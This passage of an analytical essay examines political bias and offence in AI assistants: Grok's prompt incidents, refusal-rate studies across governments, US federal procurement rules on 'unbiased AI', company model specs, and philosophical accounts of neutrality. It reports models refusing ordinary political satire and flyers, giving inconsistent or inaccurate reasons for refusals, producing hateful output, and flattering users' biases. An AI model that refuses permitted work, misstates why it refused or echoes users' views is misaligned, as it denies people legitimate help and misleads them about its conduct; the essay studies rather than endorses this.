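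xAI took Grok offline, deleted the old code and promised to publish the new system prompt. It also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts on X, so part of the repair was to add a restriction.

xAI called the episode an isolated incident, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, but changes to Grok's prompt had caused trouble twice earlier that year. In February, Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. In May, after what xAI called an unauthorised change, Grok answered questions about baseball and other subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI then promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. American lawmakers later asked the company what checks it had introduced and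 whether tests before the July update had shown any warning signs, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

Complaints about missing restrictions come from more than one political side. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of women and children without their consent. GLAAD reports that authorities in Britain, the European Union, India, France and Malaysia opened investigations or demanded information.

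### Governments that take offence

In February 2024, a user in India asked Gemini whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way, but it gave more guarded answers about Donald Trump and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister for information technology, said the answer broke Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

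Modi's supporters complained, as Trump's had a year earlier, that an assistant had treated their leader differently from another politician. The causes differed, because ChatGPT had been too cautious to praise Trump and Gemini hadn't been cautious enough about Modi. Google could have made Gemini's answers consistent by making them equally frank or equally evasive about all three leaders, and a government threatening legal action will usually prefer evasion.

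Turkey banned Grok in July 2025 for insulting the country's president, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. An assistant that avoided everything a government finds insulting would be of little use to that government's opponents.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, suggests that some models already avoid criticizing governments that restrict criticism, even when the user is in another country. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey had laws against such criticism and enforced them, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States didn't. The Board sent every request in English from Australia.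 On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones, but rates varied greatly between models.

| Model | Refused: permissive places | Refused: restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

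Local law may not explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, which suggests that some models refused because the subject was sensitive. The risk to protesters may also have led to refusals, since the models refused flyers more often than poems. Turkey's ban evidently didn't make every xAI model more cautious, because Grok 4 Fast refused nothing eight months later.

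Some models refused to write a flyer criticising leaders such as Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same flyer about Trump or King Charles III. ChatGPT did much the same in 2023, when it refused to write a poem about Trump on the grounds that it avoided politics. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is unreliable, so users who quote one as proof of a company's policy may be mistaken.

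### What a single case can prove

A screenshot can prove that a model gave a bad answer once, but not that the model is biased. Suppose an assistant fulfills 80% of requests for an admiring poem, whichever politician the poem is about. If 1,000 people each request one poem about Biden and one about Trump, about 160 will get only the Biden poem (0.8 × 0.2 = 16%), and about 160 will get only the Trump poem. Both sides can then post apparent evidence of bias, although the assistant treats the two politicians alike.

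Repeating the request helps show whether a difference is due to chance. AllSides and Brookings each saw ChatGPT favour Biden. An assistant as fair as the one in the example would do that in two independent attempts only about 2.6% of the time, so their tests are good evidence that the fault was real. They don't show how often ChatGPT treated other pairs of politicians unequally, because both used a pair that was already famous.

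The way people find such cases makes it hard to infer how common they are. GLAAD's Jenni Olson says in Tech Policy Press' *GLAAD maps where AI fails LGBTQ people and how to fix it* that Meta's promise to present both sides seemed like a red flag, so the group went looking for problems, which is a sensible way to find faults. The Oversight Board, by contrast, chose its requests in advance, repeated each five times and counted all the answers, including the unremarkable ones.

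Even a fault that the developer admits may be a poor guide to an assistant's general politics. Shellenberger uses the Gemini images to dispute claims of neutrality by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to do with the images. Gemini later came out as the most balanced model in both Hall's 2025 reader survey and the Washington Post's test, so the images were no guide to how its later models would answer political questions. Readers in Hall's survey rated Grok the most left-slanted model only weeks after it praised Hitler, though xAI had replaced the model by then. Grok also leaned left overall in the Post's test, but The Decoder reports that it took only the right's side on transgender rights, which was also Musk's side.

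## Rules and designs meant to keep assistants neutral

Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the executive order that cites Gemini's images, on 23 July 2025. The order doesn't restrict which assistants companies sell to the public, but it directs federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the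 user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

DEI is the only dogma that the White House order names, and the order describes it broadly. The description covers distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often each race or sex appears, and discriminating. It also covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model can hardly explain these concepts without incorporating them in some sense. But this list appears in the order's purpose section, and the definitions section defines neither DEI nor "ideological dogma", so officials have no clear test in the text for judging an answer about systemic racism.

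Vendors can also comply with the order easily by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or its test results to be transparent about ideological judgements. If the order is read literally, a company could satisfy the ban on built-in judgements by publishing them, although its model might still fail the requirement to be nonpartisan.

### From the order to the contracts

On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued instructions for agencies to carry out the order. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They had until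 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

An agency may ask for more if it thinks a use requires it, for instance when the public will use the model, including system prompts, the results of bias tests such as mirrored political requests, and the types of output that the vendor's filters restrict. Listing the restricted types would make a vendor describe part of its inoffensive default, but agencies don't have to request the list. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* observed that the memo reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts than like the order.

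Agencies have since written quite different rules from the same two principles. Trump's order forbids developers to encode political judgements intentionally. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is stricter in one respect, because it holds the contractor responsible for the result. Unless a user explicitly requests a perspective, the default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A model that picked up a slant from its training text would break this rule even if nobody intended the slant. The contractor must test for bias, recheck the model every year and fix problems at its own expense, and the department can withhold payment if it doesn't.

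The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, first proposed tougher rules and then retreated. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named DEI again and barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". That would have removed much of the inoffensive default from government use, whichever side the default protected, although GSA added that vendors wouldn't have to retrain their models. GSA also reserved the right to test models on its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret, so a vendor could have lost a contract over a test it had never seen.

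By June GSA had removed the clause's reference to DEI and required that contractors get written notice, an explanation and a chance to fix the problem before it ended a contract, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA had also dropped the ban on refusals (*GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*). Four civil liberties and technology groups still objected. One of them, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), warned that nobody had explained how to implement or measure "objectivity", which would leave officials to decide case by case what counted as a violation.

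The version in force since 19 October mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University. She said the change reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another of the four groups, said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

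The Pentagon did not follow GSA's retreat. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that on 20 October it sent its buyers contract templates built on the two original principles and told them that compliance was mandatory. Buyers can adapt the wording to each purchase. A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that may break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The same assistant could therefore satisfy GSA because its contractor made a reasonable effort, yet fail the Department of Energy's clause because of its answers.

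### What the companies tell their assistants

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed rules on political topics. The table compares OpenAI's categories of bias and the rules listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* with the behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks an open political question | Take an objective point of view | Give balanced information and no unsolicited opinion |
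| A user asks for one side's case | Present perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum | Make the best case for "most viewpoints" |
| A user's wording is loaded | Neither dismiss the user's viewpoint nor amplify it | Prefer neutral terms where possible |
| Someone wants to change the default | Users and developers can, by explicit instruction | Developers who use the API can |

If a user wants a speech arguing that transgender women should not compete in women's sport, both companies' rules favour writing it, even though many people on the left would find it offensive. The rules would also favour writing a speech for the other side that offended conservatives. If the user wants the speech to demean transgender people, OpenAI's root-level ban on hateful content applies, and no instruction can lift it. The rule was weaker in the first Model Spec, from 2024, where "discourage hate"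 was one of the default behaviours, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. The model still has to decide whether a sentence in the speech makes an argument or demeans somebody, and liberal and conservative raters differ on that judgement.

For one-sided requests, Anthropic wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support, a skill known as passing the Ideological Turing Test. Anthropic also rewards Claude in training for answers that fit written character traits. These include giving no personal opinion on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and not pushing people to challenge their own perspectives. Anthropic calls the process experimental and revises the traits regularly. Its January 2026 constitution also treats balance on controversial topics as a default.

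Meta and xAI have set out their aims more briefly. Meta wanted Llama 4 to explain both sides of a contentious issue without passing judgement, but this gives little guidance for a user who wants only one side. xAI's published instructions of July 2025 encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims and to assume that the media were biased, and so indicated which side Grok could offend. Google has also published rules for its models' behaviour, which *SpecEval* (discussed below) draws on.

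### Where the rules pull apart

The most obvious conflict is between accuracy and equal treatment. Read literally, the Department of Energy's clause forbids a default answer that says humans are warming the planet, because that answer disadvantages the view that they aren't. But the clause also requires accurate answers. Trump's order and Vought's memo don't rank the two principles, so they don't resolve the conflict either. The companies avoid it by requiring balance only on contested questions, which is more sensible than balancing everything but requires someone to decide which questions are contested.

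According to OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to its Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules, but acknowledges that these studies don't yet reflect broad perspectives. In a later exercise, members of the public ranked four answers to each prompt, and a model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. OpenAI warns that the model's rankings depend partly on which model is used, because the Spec leaves so much open to interpretation. Anthropic also writes its own list of traits for its assistant. Under federal contracts, the purchasing agency makes the final judgement on neutrality, and GSA's clause lets the government test for any "other factors determined by the Government".

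Anthropic's rules also conflict with one another. Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints on request, but one of its traits is to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. A persuasive essay is meant to alter people's views, and Anthropic's test of even-handedness includes hundreds of requests for such writing, in mirrored pairs. A model that followed the trait strictly could refuse both sides and still be neutral, but it would be little help to a student on a debating team. How much the trait restricts persuasive writing depends on the word "unduly", which Anthropic doesn't define.

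Wording causes a subtler problem. Many on the left find the term "illegal immigrants" offensive, and many on the right consider "undocumented migrants" a euphemism. Anthropic's preference for neutral terms may lead Claude to replace either one, and the user may feel corrected. ChatGPT has to avoid seeming to mock or endorse the user's term. The safest course is probably to use the user's term once, where it is needed for clarity, and then a plain description such as "people living in the country without permission." But Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found in experiments that loaded labels shift a model's answer, so changing the vocabulary may not be enough.

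TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* expresses doubt that the "important context" OpenAI wants ChatGPT to offer can be separated from controversy. For instance, crime rates and deaths in custody are both relevant to an answer about policing, and mentioning only one can favour a side even if every statement is true.

OpenAI and the federal government treat hidden instructions differently. OpenAI lets a developer tell the model to argue against affirmative action, even though the app's users may not know about the instruction. Trump's order permits ideological judgements only if the user prompts them or can readily see them, so the same app would probably violate the order if a federal agency bought it. On this point, the order protects users better than OpenAI's policy does.

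### Whether the rules have changed behaviour

A few sentences of instructions can change what an assistant does. Grok's instructions of July 2025 are the clearest case. In the experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, a short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that readers saw. Anthropic relies on the same effect when it puts its list of ideal behaviours into Claude's system prompt.

It is harder to show that a long policy document changes a model through training. OpenAI's newer models comply with more of the Model Spec than its older ones did, but the company acknowledges that a small part of the gain comes from judging old models by rules written after their release. OpenAI also writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so some of the gap between the Spec and how its models behave is deliberate. The companies' own tests of political bias also show improvement,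 though those tests have the limits already described.

*SpecEval* (2025), an outside study, used an automated pipeline to turn the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts. Language models then judged whether answers from 16 models followed the rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average. It scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models did better on presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgemental refusals. This is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had put more effort into answering people than into holding back. But the study measured compliance at only one time, so it can't show that the rules caused it, and the models are now old.

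The federal rules are mostly too new to have had a visible effect. GSA's clause and the Pentagon's templates date from October 2026. Older contracts may go without the new terms for longer, because agencies have to amend them only "to the extent practicable" or, failing that, when they extend them. xAI's 18-month contract to supply Grok began in September 2025, so it could run until about March 2027 on its original terms.

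### The charge that the order is itself partisan

Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the administration presents its own worldview as neutral. She says it treats efforts to reduce discrimination as ideological interference, and whatever a model produces without them as truth. She points to David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, who in December 2025 called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling". Axios reported that Sacks had also said the order was mainly aimed at DEI.

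The administration defends its policy as an effort to keep ideology out of AI models. Sacks wrote that models should "strive for the truth and be ideologically unbiased", and Vought described his memo as a way to increase trust in AI, as the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports. The White House adds that it is hesitant to regulate the private market and is only declining to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. The Gemini images of Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms give that argument some force, since they were inaccurate by any reasonable standard.

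Both sides can find support in the texts. An order that names only one side's dogma encourages officials to look for bias in one direction. But the operative rule forbids manipulation in favour of any dogma, and Vought and GSA later removed the reference to DEI. Smith's account of the administration's view of discrimination also doesn't fit every agency, because the Department of Energy requires contractors to test for demographic as well as ideological bias.

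How officials treat a model that breaks the order with right-wing output is a better test of the order than its wording. A coalition of civil society groups told the budget office that Grok violated the order, citing the model's claims about "white genocide" and its repetition of arguments used by Holocaust deniers. Hickok (2026), whose organisation belongs to the coalition, writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh".

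The administration could reply that xAI had corrected the faults, or that the version the government bought behaves differently from the public one. Outsiders can't check, because vendors test their own models and the government doesn't publish the results. Vought requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations, so Hickok's further complaint that reports of bad answers go to the vendor is only partly right. But members of the public have no such channel. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so the public can't use it to sue an agency, and enforcement rests with officials who answer to the president.

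## Whether any rule against giving offence can avoid taking sides

Under every rule now in force, an official, a company or a grading model has to judge which answers are neutral. Philosophers met this difficulty long before AI assistants existed, in separate debates about when a government may restrict people for giving offence and whether a government can be neutral between ways of life.

### When offence justifies a restriction

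Many liberals agree with the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill that the law should stop people only from harming others. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought it could also stop them from causing serious offence. Simpson (2018) explains in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* that Feinberg saw offence as a nuisance, like a foul smell or a piercing noise, which does no lasting damage but limits people's freedom by taking over their attention. Feinberg asked readers to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment while other passengers eat vomit or mutilate a corpse.

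People also take offence at harmless things, often out of prejudice. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, therefore set two conditions. Almost anyone chosen at random from the nation must be likely to feel the offence, "regardless of sect, faction, race, age, or sex", and people must be unable to avoid it without unreasonable effort. Obscenities over a loudspeaker meet the second condition, but an obscene book doesn't, because a reader can close it. In *Offense to Others* (1985), Feinberg turned these conditions into factors, weighing the intensity of the offence, the number of people who feel it and the difficulty of avoiding it against the value of the conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* also lists the speaker's motives and how long the offence lasts as factors.

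Feinberg doubted that people's offence at merely knowing about something could justify banning it. He didn't think violent pornography should be prohibited just because it deeply offends many people who never watch it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) gives his reason. Someone who wants to punish an act that nobody witnessed must either appeal to offence, which is a weak reason when nobody had to watch, or assume that the law may punish immorality as such, which Feinberg rejected. Yet he would have allowed a ban on a Nazi march through Skokie, a largely Jewish community in Illinois, even though residents who stayed indoors would have known about it without seeing it. The marchers were targeting a small group and seemed to want to frighten and insult its members.

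These conditions give little support for refusing a user's request for a rude joke, since the user has chosen to read it. The people it mocks are not in the conversation, so they could be offended only by knowing that an assistant writes such jokes. Caution is easier to justify when the user didn't ask for anything rude, or when the answer appears in public, as Grok's replies on X do. But Feinberg was writing about criminal punishment, and a company needs less justification to decline a joke than a state needs to punish someone for telling it.

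Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, object that Feinberg counted offended people without asking whether they had good reason to be offended. If enough people came to find begging offensive, his test could justify a ban on it. Simester and von Hirsch would require the conduct to be wrong as well as offensive. Wearing an ugly, luminous orange tie ordinarily wrongs nobody, but wearing one to an Irish society's St Patrick's Day ball could be an insult, and people have a claim not to be deliberately demeaned. This requirement protects speech that people merely dislike, but they would still disagree politically about which remarks are wrong, and an assistant often can't tell whether the setting makes a remark insulting.

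### Kinds of neutrality

In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten sets out the two usual definitions of a neutral state. A policy has a neutral aim if the state doesn't adopt it in order to make some way of life more or less successful. It has a neutral justification if the basic reason for it doesn't rest on a judgement that some way of life is better or worse. Patten thinks both definitions are too easy to satisfy. A government that established the majority's church purely to strengthen its own authority, without caring whether the church's teachings are true, would pass both tests. So would a company that made its assistant cautious only to reduce complaints, even if all the complaints came from supporters of one political party.

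Neutrality of effect, which Rawls considered impossible, is too hard to satisfy. Patten, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, measures the success of a way of life by how many people follow it and how easily they can do so. By that measure even basic liberties are not neutral in effect, because dull or unpopular ways of life do worse when people are free to leave them. Some critics conclude that a liberal state is biased towards individualists. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, argued that this criticism rests on a misreading of liberal theory.

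Patten instead proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to help or hinder rival ways of life equally. A council that lets any group book a field for any team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if the town has too few cricketers for a game.

### Six requests under five rules

The table applies five possible rules to six requests. It assumes adult users in the United States and mild jokes. The entries for the majority rule are guesses.

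| Request | Refuse if anyone is offended | Refuse if most people are offended | Refuse if a protected group is the target | Treat mirrored requests alike | Refuse nothing lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about Christians | Refuse | Write | Refuse | Same as for Muslims | Write |
| Joke about Muslims | Refuse | Write | Refuse | Same as for Christians | Write |
| Cartoon of Muhammad | Refuse | Draw | Unclear, because he is not a group | Depends on the mirror image | Draw |
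| Flag-burning poem | Refuse | Probably refuse | Write | Depends on the mirror image | Write |
| "Illegal immigrant" in a headline | Refuse | Probably write | Depends on whether the list includes immigration status | Same as "undocumented migrant" | Write |
| Explicit sex-education text | Refuse | Uncertain | Write | No obvious mirror image | Write |
| **Who loses** | Almost everyone who asks | Minorities, and writers with unpopular views | Comedians, and people whose objection concerns a symbol or a moral code | People whom the same words hurt more | Everyone who is offended |

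The first rule defeats itself, because refusals offend people too, and most Americans already think that others take offence too easily. Simpson adds that regulating offence probably makes people more prone to take it. He distinguishes immediate aversion from the lasting kind that develops when someone dwells on what happened. A woman who glimpses a naked man will probably soon forget it if his clothes slipped during a match, but not if he exposed himself to her aggressively. Acting on every complaint would give people more reason to dwell on what upset them. Simpson's argument is a conjecture about law, but it would apply at least as well to a company that retrained its assistant after each complaint.

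A majority rule protects people only when most others share their feelings. Simpson observes that in the disputes over *The Satanic Verses*, the Danish cartoons of Muhammad and the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, the offended people belonged to a religious minority and the mainstream considered the material fair. An assistant that followed local majorities would probably draw such a cartoon in Denmark but refuse to in Pakistan.

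Feinberg's condition that almost everyone must be offended would block much less. Going by the Cato Institute's survey, about 69% of a group split evenly between liberals and conservatives would find it hateful or offensive to say that homosexuality is a sin, which is well short of almost everyone. Even near-unanimous offence can reflect the prejudice of its time. In the early 1970s, Feinberg listed "homosexual billboards in Times Square" among the things from which people could reasonably want protection.

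A rule about protected groups would stop both jokes if it covered religion in general. It wouldn't protect people who revere a flag, because a flag isn't a group. Feinberg notes that the law has traditionally classed flag desecration with the mistreatment of corpses, as an offence against morality. Nor would the rule protect people who object to explicit sex education. These omissions support Hagendorff's claim that companies' guidelines leave out loyalty and sanctity. The rule can also burden the people it is meant to protect, such as a Muslim comedian who wants help with a routine about Ramadan.

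If an assistant refuses only what is unlawful, legislators decide what is too offensive, and their laws against offence have been applied to people on opposite sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two British cases. In 2001, a court fined the evangelist Harry Hammond for a message that included the words "Stop Homosexuality". Harry Taylor received a six-month suspended sentence after leaving anti-religious cartoons in an airport prayer room in 2010. An assistant that followed each country's law might therefore have to refuse a British user some of what it would write for an American.

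### What counts as a mirror image

The rule that an assistant should treat mirrored requests alike gives no group a veto, and researchers can test it without a survey. It is also close to Patten's neutrality of treatment. If $M(x)$ is the assistant's answer to request $x$, and $\sigma(x)$ is the mirror image of that request, the rule is

$$M(x)\approx M(\sigma(x))$$

where $\approx$ means that the two answers are even-handed. But somebody has to choose $\sigma$ before anyone can apply the rule.

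Swapping the names turns the request for a cartoon of Muhammad into one for a cartoon of Jesus. Many Christians have pictures of Jesus at home, while many Muslims object to any picture of Muhammad, however respectful. Matching the offence would require something that Christians find equally sacrilegious, such as a drawing of someone defiling a communion wafer. The company could also refuse to draw the founder of any religion. That would deny a Sunday-school teacher an ordinary picture of Jesus, while Muslims who never wanted a picture of Muhammad would lose nothing. All three policies treat mirrored requests alike, but they burden different people.

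The flag-burning poem has at least three possible counterparts: a poem praising the flag, a poem about burning a rainbow flag, and a poem about burning another country's flag. An assistant could pass a test for political bias with one pair of poems and fail it with another. The obvious counterpart to explicit sex education is a text recommending abstinence, but that text isn't explicit, so the restriction would never affect its author.

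Treating two groups identically can still affect their members unequally. Suppose a town has 900 Christians and 100 Muslims, and an assistant writes 90 jokes about each religion. That is one joke for every ten Christians and nearly one for every Muslim. Someone who cares about equal treatment will see no problem, but someone who cares about equal effects will say that each Muslim bears nine times the burden that each Christian does.

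The rule also requires a decision about which questions are open. Rosen (2009) describes a diagram from *The Uncensored War*, a 1986 book by the press scholar Daniel Hallin, that has spheres of consensus, legitimate debate and deviance. Journalists give both sides only for subjects in the sphere of legitimate debate. They take the consensus for granted and treat deviant views as unworthy of a hearing. Rosen thinks arguing with journalists about the deeper politics of their work is unproductive because they don't know they are using this model.

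Companies also decide which moral questions to treat as settled when they want an assistant to condemn slavery but take no stance on euthanasia. GLAAD objects that training data presenting equal rights as "controversial" treat a settled matter as open to debate. Critics on the right object when an assistant treats systemic racism as established, because they think it is still open to debate. Both complaints are about which questions count as settled, so they can't be resolved by tests of even-handedness, which compare an assistant's answers to mirrored requests.

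Patten offers a principled way to set some of the limits of neutrality. He bases neutrality on the value of giving everyone a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, and he accepts that this value isn't itself neutral. People who would deny others that opportunity can't demand neutral treatment for doing so. This would justify refusing to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, but it wouldn't settle how an assistant should handle the word "illegal" or the sex-education text.

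### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that no assistant can be fully neutral. They say that neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility, that a moderate answer is also a political position, and that taking no action helps whichever side is already stronger. No one can verify neutrality either, because a policy's effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. A model that answers partly by chance could be neutral on average and still give an individual user a biased answer. The point about moderation is strong against an assistant that always takes a middle position, but weaker against one that only describes the two sides.

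Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight ways to approximate neutrality.

| Where it applies | Technique | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Can keep useful information from people, such as what their rights are |
| One answer | Avoidance | Saying something related without answering | Confuses users, and a stray fact may look like an endorsement |
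| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long answers, and weak views may look as credible as strong ones |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still do harm |
| One assistant | Uniform neutrality | Responding alike whoever asks and whichever side the topic concerns | No tailoring to the user |
| One assistant | Reflective neutrality | Adopting the user's own bias | Reinforces what users already think |
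| One assistant | System transparency | Publishing the assistant's biases | Users may be swayed even when they know |
| All assistants | Neutrality through diversity | Offering assistants with different biases | Contradictory answers, and room for misinformation |

The researchers judge each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. Uniform neutrality, which includes treating mirrored requests alike, fails only on user control, while each of the other techniques fails on two criteria. These pass-or-fail judgements are the researchers' own, and they concede that a uniform assistant can still be biased. For example, it could give every user the same left-leaning answer about taxes.

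Two of the techniques would allow behaviour that most critics call bias. Reflective neutrality is hard to tell apart from sycophancy. Grok and GPT favoured opposite parties in Convovo's election test, so together they came close to neutrality by the standard of diversity, but that is little help to a voter who uses only one of them. Fisher and colleagues say that diversity works only if people know each assistant's biases, and they suggest a "political nutrition label" listing an assistant's leanings and their likely sources.

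They also tested which techniques models already used. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21%. The researchers thought that questions based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights needed a direct answer, and GPT-4o gave one 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8% of these questions and avoided another 16.7%. In Hallin's terms, the researchers had put human rights in the sphere of consensus, but Claude treated them as a matter for debate. These models are now old. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and when two people checked a small sample of its labels, the agreement rate was only 75%.

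### Designs that include several views

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three designs for an assistant whose users disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. A steerable model adopts whichever perspective the user or developer specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

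Suppose that 60% of a population prefers "illegal immigrant" and 40% prefers "undocumented migrant", and a newspaper editor asks a model for one headline. An Overton-pluralistic model offers both versions. A steerable model uses whichever term the newspaper's style guide requires. A distributional model writes "illegal immigrant" 60% of the time. This is fair across many headlines, but each editor gets only one term, which may be the wrong one for them.

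Each design still depends on a choice that takes sides. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable in the Overton design and which population to represent in the distributional one. Steering leaves the most to users, but the company still has to decide which perspectives to exclude, unless it permits contempt for any group.

Overton pluralism seems the easiest to build. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that it is compatible with the usual training, because long answers typically include a few perspectives anyway. An earlier system combined a base model with several models trained on particular communities, and needed another model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used preference training to teach a single small model to present several perspectives.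 Using one model is cheaper, but the developer still chooses which perspectives the training rewards.

Steerable models are harder to check. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models make decisions by an organisation's own policy or only arrive at the same results. In one of the fields it studied, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the policy were about equally accurate. Similarly, a moderation model could match a newspaper's past decisions while applying quite different values, and the difference would appear only in new kinds of cases.

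### Whether an impossible ideal can still rank defaults

Fisher and colleagues defend approximating neutrality by quoting Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, reads Raz as arguing that a state can't even approximate neutrality, because both helping and not helping can count as neutral. If one party can afford speechwriters and the other can't, an assistant that writes speeches for both narrows the gap between them, while one that refuses both preserves it. Both assistants treat the parties alike, and neither is obviously closer to neutral.

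Balint (2015), in *Identity Claims*, defends neutrality as an ideal that is "unrealisable yet still action-guiding" and that makes sense only for a particular range of things. Laegaard, discussing Balint's work in *Accommodating toleration*, says that on this view, states' inability to be perfectly neutral is no objection to neutrality. Zellentin (2009), in *Neutrality as a Twofold Concept*, argues that what neutrality requires depends largely on the context. A company could reasonably hold a news summariser to a different standard from a comedy-writing app.

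The ideal can rank some defaults but not others. Imagine three assistants:

| Assistant | Refuses jokes about Christians | Refuses jokes about Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% |
| B | 5% | 5% |
| C | 60% | 60% |

By the standard of equal treatment, B and C are both better than A, though neither is neutral in every sense. Someone who judges by effects might still prefer A to B if Muslims in that country suffer more from such jokes. A company therefore has to choose a kind of neutrality before it can rank the three. An advantage of equal treatment is that people can check it in the same way even if they disagree about who is vulnerable.

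Equal treatment gives no basis for choosing between B and C, because both have a gap of zero. B favours people who want to tell jokes, and C favours people who would rather nobody told them. In principle that is a choice about manners, but it has become partly partisan in the United States, where Republicans are much more likely than Democrats to worry only about oversensitivity. A company that chose C would therefore come closer to what Democrats say they want, and one that chose B would come closer to what Republicans say they want, even though either company would treat both religions identically. Letting users change the setting makes the choice matter less, but the company still has to pick a default for users who never change it.
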